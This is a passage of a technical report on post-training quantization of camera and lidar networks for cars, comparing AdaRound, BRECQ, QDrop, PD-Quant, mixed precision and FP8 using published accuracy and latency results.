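| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Factor s | 10 | 0.3 |
| Largest weight in the first layer | 12.7 → 1.27 | 0.12 → 0.40 |
| Largest weight in the next layer | 0.127 → 1.27 | 1.33 → 0.40 |

The first layer's step shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. Channel B's weights become 0.40, 0.133 and −0.10, which round to 0.40, 0.13 and −0.10. With inputs of 2, 3 and 1, the channel outputs 1.09, which the next layer's smaller weights scale down to the equivalent of 0.327. The correct value is 0.33, and the result without equalization is 0.20. Coarser rounding of channel B's weights in the next layer offsets part of this gain. That layer's step stays at about 0.01, so its weights for channel B now span 40 steps on each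 side of zero instead of 127, while those for channel A span 127 instead of 12.

Equalization raised the 8-bit accuracy of MobileNetV2 from 0.11% to 69.91%, compared with 71.72% for the original floating-point model. The gain was limited because a scaling factor below 1 enlarges the channel's bias, which can widen the range of the activations. If a channel's values before ReLU average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, they almost never fall below 2, so the quantization levels between 0 and 2 are almost never used. Nagel and colleagues subtract 2 from such a channel's bias and add the missing contribution to the next layer's bias. This raised 8-bit accuracy to 70.92% but lowered floating-point accuracy by 0.13 points, because a few values do fall below the amount subtracted.

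Equalization works only for ReLU and other functions made of straight segments. GELU and SiLU, which many recent detectors use, don't scale in this way. ReLU6 needs a different cap for each channel after rescaling, so Nagel and colleagues replaced it with plain ReLU, which lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. The two layers must also follow each other directly, with no branch between them. Equalization therefore applies only inside each block in networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output.

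### Bias correction

Rounding errors ΔW in the weights also shift a layer's average output by ΔW·E[x], and subtracting this amount from the bias removes the shift:

b′ = b − ΔW·E[x]

Without equalization, average inputs of 2, 3 and 1 shifted channel B's output by −0.13. Adding 0.13 to the bias cancels this shift and raises the confidence of the distant pedestrian in the earlier example from 0.29 back to 0.31. This requires no extra computation on the chip, because the layer already adds a bias.

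Engineers can measure E[x] on unlabelled images. If the previous layer uses batch normalization followed by ReLU, they can also calculate it without any. The learned offset β and scale γ give the mean and standard deviation of the values before ReLU. Assuming a bell curve, the mean after ReLU is

E[x] = γ·φ(β/γ) + β·Φ(β/γ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area beneath it up to that point. For β = γ = 1, the mean is 1.08.

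The correction is exact only if the inputs have the same average as the data used to calculate the correction. Suppose the average inputs at night are 1, 3 and 1 instead of 2, 3 and 1. The shift is then −0.11, so the correction of 0.13 overshoots by 0.02. This error is smaller than the uncorrected 0.11, but a larger change in the scene could leave a larger error.

With both methods combined, the 8-bit MobileNetV2 reached 71.19%, slightly more than the 70.65% it reached with a separate scale for each channel and no correction. The detector and segmenter built on it, which had fallen to 10.63 mAP and 41.40 mIoU, recovered to 67.91 and 72.33, both within 0.7 points of their floating-point scores. The two methods probably add little at 8 bits on a chip that supports a separate weight scale for each channel. They also fail at lower precision. In a test a year later, the same segmenter scored only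 14.45 mIoU with 4-bit weights.

### AdaRound: choosing the direction of each rounding

Rounding each weight to the nearest level minimizes the error in each weight, but not the error in the layer's output. Suppose two weights each lie 0.4 steps above a level. Rounding down gives an error of −0.4 steps, and rounding up gives +0.6. The average squared error in the output is

Δw₁²·E[x₁²] + Δw₂²·E[x₂²] + 2Δw₁Δw₂·E[x₁x₂]

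Let both inputs have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.5.

| Rounding | Weight errors, in steps | Squared output error |
|---|---|---|
| Both down (nearest) | −0.4, −0.4 | 0.48 |
| One up, one down | +0.6, −0.4 | 0.28 |
| Both up | +0.6, +0.6 | 1.08 |

Rounding one of the two weights away from its nearest value reduces the output error by 42%, because their rounding errors partly cancel. Rounding both to nearest would be best if the average product of their inputs were zero. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so their average product is zero only if the two inputs are never active together.

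In *Up or Down?* (2020), Nagel, Amjad and colleagues showed how much the choice of rounding weights up or down affects accuracy in a real network. They quantized only the first layer of ResNet-18, a small classifier with 69.68% accuracy before quantization, to 4 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest level reduced accuracy to 52.29%. They then tried 100 random combinations of rounding up and down, with each weight more likely to go to its nearer level. Of these, 48 gave higher accuracy than rounding to nearest, and the best reached 63.06%. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, reduced accuracy to 0.10%.

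Their method, AdaRound (adaptive rounding), looks for a good combination. It starts from the effect of small weight changes on the network's loss:

ΔL ≈ gᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw

Here g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A fully trained network has a gradient close to zero, so the second term dominates. H is too large to compute for most layers, so Nagel and colleagues make the strong assumptions that layers do not interact and that each output channel affects the loss separately and equally on every image. This leaves the squared error in each channel's output, E[(Δw·x)²], which can be computed without labels or knowledge of the rest of the network. The simplification did not reduce accuracy in the ResNet-18 test, where the first layer gave 69.39% with the squared output error and 68.62% with H.

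Searching every combination is still impossible, since a channel with 2,304 weights has 2²³⁰⁴ of them. AdaRound therefore gives each weight a continuous variable h between 0 and 1:

w̃ = s · clamp(⌊w/s⌋ + h, qmin, qmax)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so h = 0 selects the level below and h = 1 the level above. Gradient descent then adjusts all these variables to minimize

‖Wx − W̃x‖² + λ Σ (1 − |2h − 1|^β)

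The second term is a penalty that is largest at h = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The optimization starts with a high β, which makes the penalty almost flat except near 0 and 1, so the variables can move freely. As β falls, the penalty pushes each variable to 0 or 1. In the final version, the quantized layer receives inputs from the layers already quantized, so it can compensate for their errors, and the outputs are compared after ReLU. These two changes raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 by about two points.

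The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly with 4-bit weights, one scale per layer and floating-point activations. For MobileNetV2, Nagel and colleagues applied equalization before AdaRound.

| Network | Floating point | Rounding to nearest | AdaRound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.68 | 23.99 | 68.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.07 | 35.60 | 75.23 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.40 | 1.67 | 75.76 |
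| MobileNetV2 | 71.72 | 8.09 | 69.78 |

Also quantizing the activations to 8 bits lowered accuracy by at most another 0.53 points. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the DeepLabV3+ segmenter scored 6.09 mIoU with rounding to nearest and 70.86 with AdaRound, which is 97% of its floating-point score of 72.94.

AdaRound took ten minutes for ResNet-18 on a desktop GPU. It used 1,024 to 2,048 unlabelled images for classifiers and 512 for the segmenter. With 256 images, ResNet-18 stayed within two points of its floating-point accuracy. *Neural Network Quantization with AI Model Efficiency Toolkit (AIMET)* (2022), which describes Qualcomm's quantization software, gives a similar range of 500 to 2,000 samples for vision tasks.

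AdaRound does not choose the quantization scale, and a poor scale limits the accuracy it can recover. ResNet-18 reached 61.96% accuracy with min-max weight ranges and 68.60% when the scale minimized the squared error in the weights.

AdaRound's largest gains come at 4 bits, but it can also help at 8, as it did in LiDAR-PTQ.

### BRECQ: matching blocks instead of layers

AdaRound corrects one layer at a time, so it can't accept a larger error in one layer to reduce the error in the next. *BRECQ* (2021) compares the outputs of whole blocks, such as the few layers between two residual connections, and adjusts the rounding of all the layers in a block together. It also weights output errors by their effect on the loss, estimated from gradients.

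How much BRECQ improves on AdaRound depends on the network. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *QDrop*, tested both methods with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations. MobileNetV2 scored 53.34% with BRECQ and 41.52% with AdaRound, while ResNet-18 scored 64.80% and 64.14%, respectively. These tests kept the first layer's output at 8 bits, which Wei and colleagues say may not be practical on hardware.

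Later work has questioned parts of the theory behind both methods. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) found that the second-order formula underestimated the increase in loss by more than a factor of ten, and that the effects of quantizing single layers did not add up to the effect of quantizing them all. These errors matter less for AdaRound because it only needs the formula to rank one rounding above another. Across the 100 random roundings that Nagel and colleagues tested, the formula's estimate clearly correlated with measured accuracy.

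*FIMA-Q* (2025) found that on vision transformers, BRECQ's weighting of errors generally did worse than plain squared error because it relied on an inaccurate estimate. *Pack-PTQ* (2025) criticizes the use of fixed blocks, which ignores dependencies between blocks, and combines several blocks into larger "packs".

### QDrop: exposing the weights to activation errors

AdaRound and BRECQ originally chose how to round the weights while the activations were still in floating point, so the weights came out the same whether the activations were later quantized to 8 bits or 2. Wei and colleagues showed that this fails badly at very low precision. With 2-bit weights and activations, ResNet-18 reached 18.88% accuracy. Quantizing the activations while choosing the weights raised this to 45.74%. Surprisingly, quantizing only the activations of earlier blocks, and leaving those of the current block in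 floating point, raised it further to 48.07%.

QDrop goes further by randomly leaving each activation value in floating point with a probability of one half in each pass of the optimization, and quantizing the rest. The finished network quantizes all activations. With this method, ResNet-18 reached 51.14% accuracy.

Wei and colleagues explain the gain by treating an activation error as a change in the weights. For a fully connected layer, if rounding multiplies activation a_j by 1 + u_j, the output is

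Σ w_ij (1 + u_j) a_j

which is the same as multiplying the weight w_ij by 1 + u_j and leaving the activation alone. Random dropping therefore exposes the network to many small changes in its weights, and the optimization favours solutions whose loss barely changes under them.

The method also helped detectors. The table shows mAP on COCO with 4-bit weights and activations.

| Detector and backbone | Floating point | AdaRound | BRECQ | QDrop |
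|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 38.56 | 34.47 | 34.59 | 36.96 |
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNetV2 | 33.47 | 26.11 | 26.58 | 30.88 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 36.80 | 33.51 | 33.47 | 35.67 |
| RetinaNet, MobileNetV2 | 32.63 | 24.99 | 24.84 | 29.75 |

Wei and colleagues say that 4-bit quantization hardly affects Faster R-CNN, but the 4-bit versions lost 1.6 and 2.6 points even with the detection head in floating point. QDrop's advantage also depends on coarsely quantized activations. With 2-bit weights and 8-bit activations, BRECQ scored slightly higher than QDrop on two of the three RetinaNets, though BRECQ had the easier 8-bit setting for the first layer. Since cars mostly use 8-bit activations, QDrop is likely to help them less than the 4-bit results suggest.

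### PD-Quant: matching the final predictions

The size of a change in a block's output does not reliably show whether the network's answer will change, so *PD-Quant* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares predictions instead. Like DetPTQ and LiDAR-PTQ, it passes each quantized block's output through the rest of the floating-point network. It then adjusts the activation scales and the rounding of the weights to reduce the KL divergence between the resulting class probabilities and the original ones.

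PD-Quant's gains over QDrop are confined to very low precision. With 4-bit weights and activations, ResNet-18 scored 69.23% with PD-Quant and 69.17% with QDrop. At 2 bits, the scores were 53.14% and 51.42%. PD-Quant took 1.11 hours for ResNet-18 and 2.68 hours for MobileNetV2, compared with 0.43 and 0.93 hours for QDrop. Liu and colleagues point out that quantization-aware training of ResNet-18 takes 120 hours.

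### Overfitting the calibration images

Choosing a few hundred scales from 1,024 images is fairly safe, but choosing a rounding direction for millions of weights is risky because the optimization can find a combination that works only for those images. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights and activations on the 1,024 calibration images and on new ones. The floating-point network scores about 71% on both.

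| What the optimization matches | Calibration images | New images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outputs, all activations quantized | 69.54 | 45.77 | Wei and colleagues |
| Block outputs, with random dropping | 66.11 | 51.14 | Wei and colleagues |
| Final predictions only | 70.51 | 1.07 | Liu and colleagues |
| Final predictions and block outputs | 71.09 | 49.16 | Liu and colleagues |
| Both, with random dropping | 68.26 | 52.74 | Liu and colleagues |

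A network matched only on its final predictions was almost perfect on the calibration images but useless on any others. The reason may be that final predictions provide too few numbers to constrain the weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but its 1,000 class scores for each of 1,024 images provide only about a million numbers to match. Its last block has 4.7 million weights and outputs 25,088 values per image, or about 26 million in total. Matching the outputs of each block therefore constrains the weights much more tightly, although neighbouring values are similar, so they provide fewer than 26 million independent constraints.

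Optimizing one block at a time is a compromise between optimizing each layer separately and optimizing the whole network at once. *Leveraging Inter-Layer Dependency for Post-Training Quantization*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, proposes optimizing all layers together to capture every dependency between them. However, it lists a higher risk of overfitting as one of the difficulties, and adds a regularization term for the activations.

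Engineers have several ways to limit overfitting:

- They can keep the weights close to the original. AdaRound moves each weight by less than one step, and a version that let the weights move further scored 66.63% on 4-bit ResNet-18, compared with 68.60%. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) supports this with theory for a related method, OPTQ. It derives a bound in which the error on new data depends both on the error on the calibration data and on the distance from the original weights.
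- They can combine a comparison of final outputs with one of intermediate outputs, as PD-Quant does. LiDAR-PTQ likewise adds each layer's own output error to the difference in final detections.
- They can drop activation quantization at random. In tests by Wei and colleagues, this gave results with half the calibration images comparable to those of the full set without dropping.
- They can correct the calibration data. PD-Quant adjusts each block's inputs so that their means and variances match those stored in batch normalization, which reflect the whole training set. This added only about 0.3 points for 2-bit ResNet-18.

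The most direct remedy is to calibrate with more varied images. To estimate how much accuracy a small calibration set loses, Wei and colleagues chose rounding directions using all of ImageNet and trained the network end to end. Accuracy at 2 bits rose from 46.64% to 57.49%. Not all of that gain comes from the extra data, but the restriction to rounding up or down is clearly not the main limit on accuracy.

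The images also need to resemble those the network will see. A 4-bit ResNet-18 corrected with QDrop on COCO photographs scored 68.94% on ImageNet, almost the same as when corrected on ImageNet images. It scored 52.88% when corrected on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. For a car, the frames should also come from many separate drives. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 1,024 frames from one drive contain far less information than 1,024 frames from many drives.

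Engineers can easily detect overfitting by checking whether the quantized network differs from the original much more on a second set of unlabelled images than on the calibration set.

### Which methods still lead?

Much of QDrop's original lead over BRECQ came from quantizing activations during optimization, which BRECQ can also do. MQBench's *Image Classification Benchmark*, an open comparison of quantization methods, does this for AdaRound, BRECQ and QDrop. With 3-bit weights and activations, QDrop still led on all five classifiers, but its lead over BRECQ was at most 4.2 points, compared with 35 points on MobileNetV2 in the QDrop paper.

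No single method is best for every network and bit width. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (2025) compares AdaRound, BRECQ, QDrop and PD-Quant on four networks using CIFAR-100. With 4-bit weights and activations, PD-Quant was the most accurate on three networks and BRECQ on the fourth. With 2-bit weights, BRECQ was the most accurate on two networks, and QDrop and PD-Quant on one each. AdaRound was the least accurate in every case.

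Detection results are more relevant to cars, though less complete. In the 2026 tests of InlierQ, BRECQ was almost lossless on camera detectors at 8 bits and fell behind only at 4. Lidar detectors are harder to quantize accurately, even at 8 bits. Zhou and colleagues tested both versions of CenterPoint in INT8 and found that BRECQ, QDrop and PD-Quant lost between 1.25 and 4.54 points, while LiDAR-PTQ lost almost nothing. General methods designed for photographs may therefore not be enough for lidar.

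*Channel-Wise and Token-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Visual State Space Duality* (2026) tests a newer type of backbone that replaces attention with an operation that requires less computation. With 4-bit weights and activations, min-max calibration and SmoothQuant reduced the detectors to less than 1 mAP, while the proposed method, CTOAC, lost 1.7 points on the smaller detector and 1.2 on the larger. At 6 bits, the smaller segmentation model lost little accuracy with either CTOAC or min-max calibration, falling from 47.8 mIoU to 47.5 and 47.3, respectively. The paper does not compare CTOAC with any of the reconstruction methods.

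The same gap affects the evidence on bird's-eye-view networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PTQAT*, quantized only the weights of four 3D detectors to 4 bits, using min-max ranges and rounding to nearest. BEVFormer fell from 41.6 to 23.2 mAP on nuScenes, and BEVDepth4D from 40.8 to 35.4. ResNet-18 scored 0.23% with the same ranges and rounding, and AdaRound raised that to 61.96%. The detectors' losses are therefore a poor guide to what post-training quantization can achieve on such networks. Testing them with AdaRound or QDrop would take little compute and would show how much of the loss these methods can recover.

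Newer methods mostly build on older ones. *VisionMX* (2026), which quantizes vision models to formats with block-wise scaling, still reconstructs the network block by block, with a continuous rounding variable for each weight and learned changes to the biases. For an 8-bit camera network, it is sensible to start with per-channel scales and a well-chosen range, then apply bias correction and AdaRound if the accuracy loss is still too large. QDrop and comparisons of final outputs become worthwhile below 8 bits or on lidar.

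### What changes in the network

| Method | Images needed | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer equalization | none | weights and biases of neighbouring layers |
| Bias correction | none with batch normalization, otherwise an unlabelled set | biases |
| AdaRound | about 250 to 2,000, unlabelled | rounding direction of each weight |
| BRECQ, QDrop, PD-Quant | usually about 1,000, unlabelled | rounding directions and activation scales |

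These methods leave the training data, the labels and the arrangement of layers unchanged, except that equalization replaces ReLU6. The developers' records of data collection, labelling and training therefore remain valid. The original network's measured accuracy does not carry over, because the corrected network computes a different function. It may miss different objects even if its average accuracy is the same.

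Equalization is the easiest change to check, because engineers can run the rescaled network in floating point before quantizing it and compare its outputs with the original's. The outputs should match, apart from small differences caused by adjusting the biases and removing the ReLU6 caps. AdaRound and its successors can't be checked this way, because their changes exist only in the rounded weights.

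With these methods, the calibration images also help determine the weights, so they must not be reused to test the network. A supplier that wants to reproduce the network has to keep the images, the software version and the random seed. AdaRound's average accuracy on ResNet-18 varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds, but two runs can round individual weights differently and disagree on individual images.

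## What is gained by keeping some layers at higher precision?

Some layers remain unsafe to quantize even after their weights are corrected. LiDAR-PTQ left the first and last layers of its detectors in floating point, and the DEEPX tool that quantized DETR without accuracy loss left most of the transformer in FP32. In mixed precision, engineers do this systematically, running most layers in INT8 and keeping the most sensitive ones in a higher-precision format such as FP16. The higher-precision layers slow inference. Shin measured about one second per image for DETR quantized with the DEEPX tool. The FP32 part, which ran on the host processor, took 88% of that time, and the INT8 part took 4%.

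### Spending a budget of milliseconds

A network with 23 layers has 2²³, or about 8.4 million, possible combinations of INT8 and FP16, far too many to test. Engineers instead measure each layer's sensitivity, meaning the accuracy the network loses when only that layer runs in INT8. They also time each layer in both formats. Suppose four layers give these results:

| Layer | Points lost in INT8 | Extra time in FP16 | Points recovered per ms |
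|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.5 ms | 12 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.1 ms | 20 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.6 ms | 2.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 ms | 0.5 |

With 1 ms to spend, B and A are the best purchases. They use 0.6 ms, and C no longer fits. A simple greedy search works like this:

1. Quantize one layer at a time, with the rest in floating point, and record the loss.
2. Time each layer in both formats on the target chip.
3. Start with the whole network in INT8 and move the layer that recovers the most accuracy per millisecond to FP16.
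4. Rebuild the network and measure its accuracy and total time on the chip.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the accuracy is good enough or the time runs out.

Step 4 matters because the losses of single layers don't add up, as DETR showed, and neither do their times.

Pandey, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Mixed Precision Algorithm for Post-Training Quantization*, start with every layer at the highest precision and lower the least sensitive layers first. They rank layers by how much quantizing each one changes the network's output, which requires no labels. They also lower the precision of weights and activations together when both feed the same operation, because a chip may, for example, support 4-bit weights only with 8-bit activations.

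They compared their mixed networks with plain 8-bit ones that need the same number of bit operations, a measure that scales each multiplication by the bit widths of its operands. The mixed networks could use 4-bit weights in some layers to offset 16-bit activations in others. Scores are percent accuracy, or mIoU for DeepLabV3.

| Network | Floating point | All 8-bit | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.67 | 12.40 | 74.28 |
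| ViT | 81.31 | 18.83 | 80.58 |
| DeepLabV3, MobileNetV3 backbone | 68.87 | 57.84 | 67.00 |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.04 | 68.75 | 71.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 75.95 | 75.95 |

Mixed precision helps most when a few layers have large outliers. ResNet-50 gains nothing because its layers are about equally sensitive. The ViT result probably overstates the benefit, since other 8-bit methods reduced a small ViT's accuracy by only one or two points. Bit operations are also only a proxy for latency.

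### How conversions cancel the speed gain

An FP16 layer between two INT8 layers needs a conversion on each side. For the earlier layer with 133 million output values, converting those values from INT8 to FP16 means reading 133 megabytes and writing 266, which takes about 1.5 ms on a chip that moves 273 gigabytes per second. Converting a result of the same size back takes another 1.5 ms. Software can sometimes avoid most of this traffic by merging a conversion with the neighbouring layer.

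Converting between precisions takes time, which can change which layers are worth keeping at FP16. If conversions add 0.3 ms for each isolated FP16 layer in the table, layer A now recovers 7.5 points per millisecond and layer B only 5. A uses 0.8 ms of the budget, which leaves too little for B. But if A and B are adjacent, they share one pair of conversions and take 0.9 ms together, which is within the budget.

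A change of format can also prevent operator fusion, in which the software combines several operations, such as a convolution and the ReLU after it, so that the values between them never go out to memory. In *RAMP*, Población-Criado, Garcia-Gasulla and Quinones (2026) found that on ARM processors, leaving a layer in FP32 because INT8 hardly speeds it up can slow the whole network by breaking up fused operations. They chose which layers to keep at higher precision by sensitivity alone, using a clustering algorithm to identify the sensitive ones. Their networks ran 1.81 times as fast as FP32 on average, with almost no loss of accuracy.

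### PointPillars: one layer or three?

The lidar detector PointPillars has 23 layers with weights. *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* describes a greedy search that ranks these layers by how much quantizing them lowers accuracy, ignoring the time each layer takes. The first layer, which processes the raw lidar points, is the most sensitive, followed by the layer that predicts the boxes and an early convolution. The table shows mAP on the KITTI driving dataset and the time per frame with post-training quantization.

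| Version | mAP | Jetson Orin | Desktop GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 64.64 | 32.91 ms | 3.713 ms |
| FP16 | 64.58 | 18.27 ms | 1.866 ms |
| INT8 | 13.12 | 14.77 ms | 1.774 ms |
| INT8, first layer in FP16 | 61.36 | 14.29 ms | 1.463 ms |
| INT8, first and box layers in FP16 | 62.21 | 17.91 ms | 1.797 ms |
| INT8, all three in FP16 | 63.84 | 18.40 ms | 1.837 ms |

Keeping one layer in FP16 recovers 48 of the 51 points that full INT8 quantization loses, and the network runs slightly faster. This mixed-precision network also scores higher than the all-INT8 network trained with quantization-aware training, which reached 58.24.

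Keeping a second and third layer in FP16 is not worthwhile on the Orin. Based on separate timings, the three FP16 layers together should add only about 0.15 ms to the INT8 network, but the measured increase is 3.6 ms, which the researchers attribute to conversions between precisions. This makes the three-layer version both slower and less accurate than the plain FP16 network. The version with one FP16 layer takes 22% less time than plain FP16 but loses 3.2 points of mAP, so its value depends on whether the car needs the 4 ms it saves.

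The same researchers calibrated with only four lidar frames. In a version with the first layer in FP32, mAP was 23.82% (presumably percentage points) higher with four frames than with 4,096. They used min-max ranges, which grew wider as they added frames. The effect was similar for easy, moderate and hard objects, and they conclude that the small set is safe in high-risk scenes.

The result shows only that this network tolerates clipping better than coarse steps, and that min-max is a bad rule for setting its range. Four random frames limit the range only if they happen to contain no outlier. LiDAR-PTQ's range search can clip outliers deliberately while still using hundreds of frames.

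### Does SQNR find the right layers?

Testing accuracy once per layer takes time and labelled data, so engineers often rank layers by SQNR, the ratio of signal to quantization noise. Yu and colleagues used SQNR to diagnose PETR, for example. Shin, at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, tested whether a layer's SQNR predicts how much accuracy changes when that layer is in INT8. Across 21 layers of an image classifier, the rank correlation was −0.03, which means there was almost no relation between the two rankings.

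This result is a reason not to use SQNR to rank layers that all lose almost no accuracy when quantized. The classifier was probably ResNet-18, which Shin used elsewhere in the study and which has 21 layers with weights. In another classifier test, Shin reports that 8-bit quantization lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. On 50,000 images that is 60 answers, or about three per layer. Quantization also corrects some wrong answers, so chance can easily reorder layers with such small losses. With only 21 layers, the true correlation could also be as high as about 0.4.

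Pandey and colleagues had more success with SQNR, but under different conditions. In the networks that gained most from mixed precision, some activations had far lower SQNR than others, whereas the ResNets had uniformly high values. They also quantized one layer at a time and measured the noise at the network's final output, which excluded any noise that later layers removed. Because the output signal is the same whichever layer is quantized, ranking layers by this SQNR is almost the same as ranking them by the squared error in the output.

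Población-Criado and colleagues compared 13 sensitivity measures on four classifiers trained to recognize AI-generated images. They checked how many of the truly most sensitive layers each measure placed at the top of its list. The best measures compared the final class probabilities before and after quantization, and found over 76% of these layers on average. One was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

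JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

Here P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and D is the KL divergence from the section on calibration.

Mixed-precision networks were then built from the rankings and run on two processors, which gave eight combinations of network and processor. Accuracy fell by more than 15 points in four of the eight when the rankings were based on gradients, and in two when they were based on weight statistics. Rankings based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence caused no drop of that size. Output measures such as this one have an advantage because accuracy depends on the same class scores, but that is also a good reason to use them. On TinyViT, the only vision transformer tested, no measure correlated significantly with the accuracy loss per layer.

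Noise at the output is therefore a reasonable way to find a layer that ruins a network. It is a poor way to choose between two layers that both lose almost nothing, but little accuracy depends on that choice, so engineers can decide it by speed. For a detector, they should compare boxes as well as class scores. (PTQAT also compares layers, to decide which ones to retrain.)

### Quantizing a driving network by module

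Ji and colleagues quantized whole modules of UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a path from camera images, and tested the networks on 220 short routes in a driving simulator. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The simulation kept running while the network computed, so slow networks reacted late.

| Modules in INT8 | UniAD: frames per second | UniAD: driving score | VAD: frames per second | VAD: driving score |
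|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 38.92 | 57.80 | 34.46 |
| Feature extraction | 28.3 | 36.59 | 69.93 | 34.95 |
| Detection and later modules | 25 | 29.53 | 66.67 | 29.83 |
| All | 31 | 29.57 | 71.43 | 28.80 |

Quantizing only feature extraction, which includes the backbone and the bird's-eye-view encoder, gave 70% of the possible speed gain on UniAD and 89% on VAD. It also cut energy per frame by 26% and 38%, respectively. The 2.3-point loss on UniAD may be partly random, since UniAD's score once fell by 1.9 points when the network ran faster in a separate test of frame rates. The nine-point loss from quantizing the later modules is much harder to explain by chance.

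Ji and colleagues recommend higher precision for the planning branch. Their results support protecting the later modules as a group, but they did not quantize planning separately from detection and prediction. They also ran the tests on desktop GPUs, and what they call "all" leaves out some attention layers with long inputs. The best split between higher and lower precision could be different on a car's chip. In PointPillars, by contrast, the most sensitive layer was at the input.

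### A genetic search on BEVFusion

BEVFusion merges camera images and lidar into one bird's-eye view. In the master's thesis *Post-Training Quantization of a Transformer-based Autonomous Driving Neural Network*, Gaddi (2025) assigned 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits to each of BEVFusion's 108 quantized layers, which allows about 10⁶⁵ combinations. A genetic algorithm kept the combinations with the best trade-off between size and error, then mixed and mutated them to produce the next generation. At seven seconds per candidate, a search of 50 generations with 100 candidates each would take about ten hours.

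| Version | mAP | NDS | Size reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point | 61.30 | 56.05 | none |
| 8-bit weights throughout | 61.40 | 56.12 | 4 times |
| 4-bit weights throughout | 60.43 | 55.47 | 8 times |
| Best mixed version | 58.74 | 54.22 | 9.7 times |

In the thesis's results, the mixed version is less accurate than the uniform 4-bit one, although Gaddi writes the opposite. The search reduced the model's size from about 18 to 15 megabytes and lowered mAP by 1.7 points. Gaddi gives no running times, and a chip without 2-bit arithmetic would not run the 2-bit layers any faster. The 8-bit result may also be optimistic, because the activations had per-channel scales, which are impractical on integer hardware.

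The NDS figures also cannot show whether quantization makes the heading estimates worse, because NDS caps the average heading error at 1 and the floating-point network's error is already 1.55 radians. That is about what random guessing would produce, which suggests a fault in the test setup.

When Gaddi judged the search candidates by their final boxes instead of by the similarity of intermediate activations, NDS rose from 51.62 to 54.22 and the network was smaller.

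### FP8 and 4-bit floating point

Low-precision floating point handles outliers differently, by spacing its levels farther apart as values get larger. The common FP8 format E4M3 has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Its levels are 0.125 apart from 1 to 2 and 0.25 apart from 2 to 4, and the gap keeps doubling at each power of two up to the largest value, 448. Very close to zero, the spacing is even.

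In the earlier outlier example, INT8 had to cover a value of 25.4, so it rounded 0.337 to 0.40 and 0.08 to zero. If FP8 maps 25.4 to 448, then 0.337 becomes 0.340 and 0.08 becomes 0.078. The outlier hardly affects the small values because most FP8 levels are still near zero.

FP8 represents large values less precisely than INT8 does. If a layer has no outliers and its values lie between −2.54 and 2.54, INT8 has an error of at most 0.01, while FP8 rounds 2.30 to 2.36. For box coordinates from 0 to 640 pixels, INT8 can use steps of 2.5 pixels, but FP8 has steps of 46 pixels beyond pixel 366. An output layer that predicts absolute positions therefore still needs FP16 or a different way of encoding the box.

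The usual 4-bit floating-point format, E2M1, can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest is 12 times the smallest non-zero one, compared with 7 times for a symmetric 4-bit integer, so the format alone gives little protection against outliers. Chips therefore combine it with block-wise scaling. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, stores one 8-bit scale for each block of 16 values, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per value.

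The evidence on vision networks is thin. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* includes INT8 and FP8 tests of the tracking network described earlier, but the scenes are simulated warehouses with fixed cameras. In INT8, also quantizing the attention layers lowered the tracking score from 47.8% to 35.2%. It also reduced the speed from 36.1 to 31.4 frames per second, perhaps because of extra conversions. In FP8, quantizing those layers barely changed the score, from 44.2% to 44.3%, or the speed, from 77.8 to 77.3 frames per second. Each person kept the same tracking ID for about 60 seconds on average, as before quantization.

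These results suggest that attention tolerates FP8 better, which fits how the format treats outliers. They don't prove it, because the two tests used different GPUs and different software to prepare the network, and the researchers rule out a direct comparison. The FP8 version also kept some sensitive operations at higher precision. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned the network with some layers in FP8. It ran 48% faster and still detected objects with high confidence, but it gave even stationary objects a new identity in every frame.

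None of these tests used 4-bit floating point (FP4). NVIDIA's FP4 figure for Thor describes only how fast the chip can calculate, so a supplier would still have to measure how many objects a detector misses at that precision.

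## When does quantization-aware training recover more, and at what cost?

Quantization-aware training (QAT) can recover far more accuracy than post-training quantization (PTQ), but much of that advantage disappears if engineers do PTQ well. *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT* compares the two directly. The table shows mAP on KITTI for the lidar detector from the previous section, which scored 64.64 in floating point.

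| Version | PTQ | QAT |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 throughout | 13.12 | 58.24 |
| First layer in FP16 | 61.36 | 61.40 |
| First and box layers in FP16 | 62.21 | 62.88 |
| All three sensitive layers in FP16 | 63.84 | 64.47 |

Quantization-aware training recovered 45 points when every layer ran in INT8, but only 0.04 points when the first layer ran in FP16. INT8 represents the first layer badly, and training only partly made up for this. Running that layer in FP16 left little to recover.

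### Simulated rounding and the straight-through estimator

If Q stands for the simulated rounding of weights and activations during QAT, a layer computes

y = f(Q(W) · Q(x) + b)

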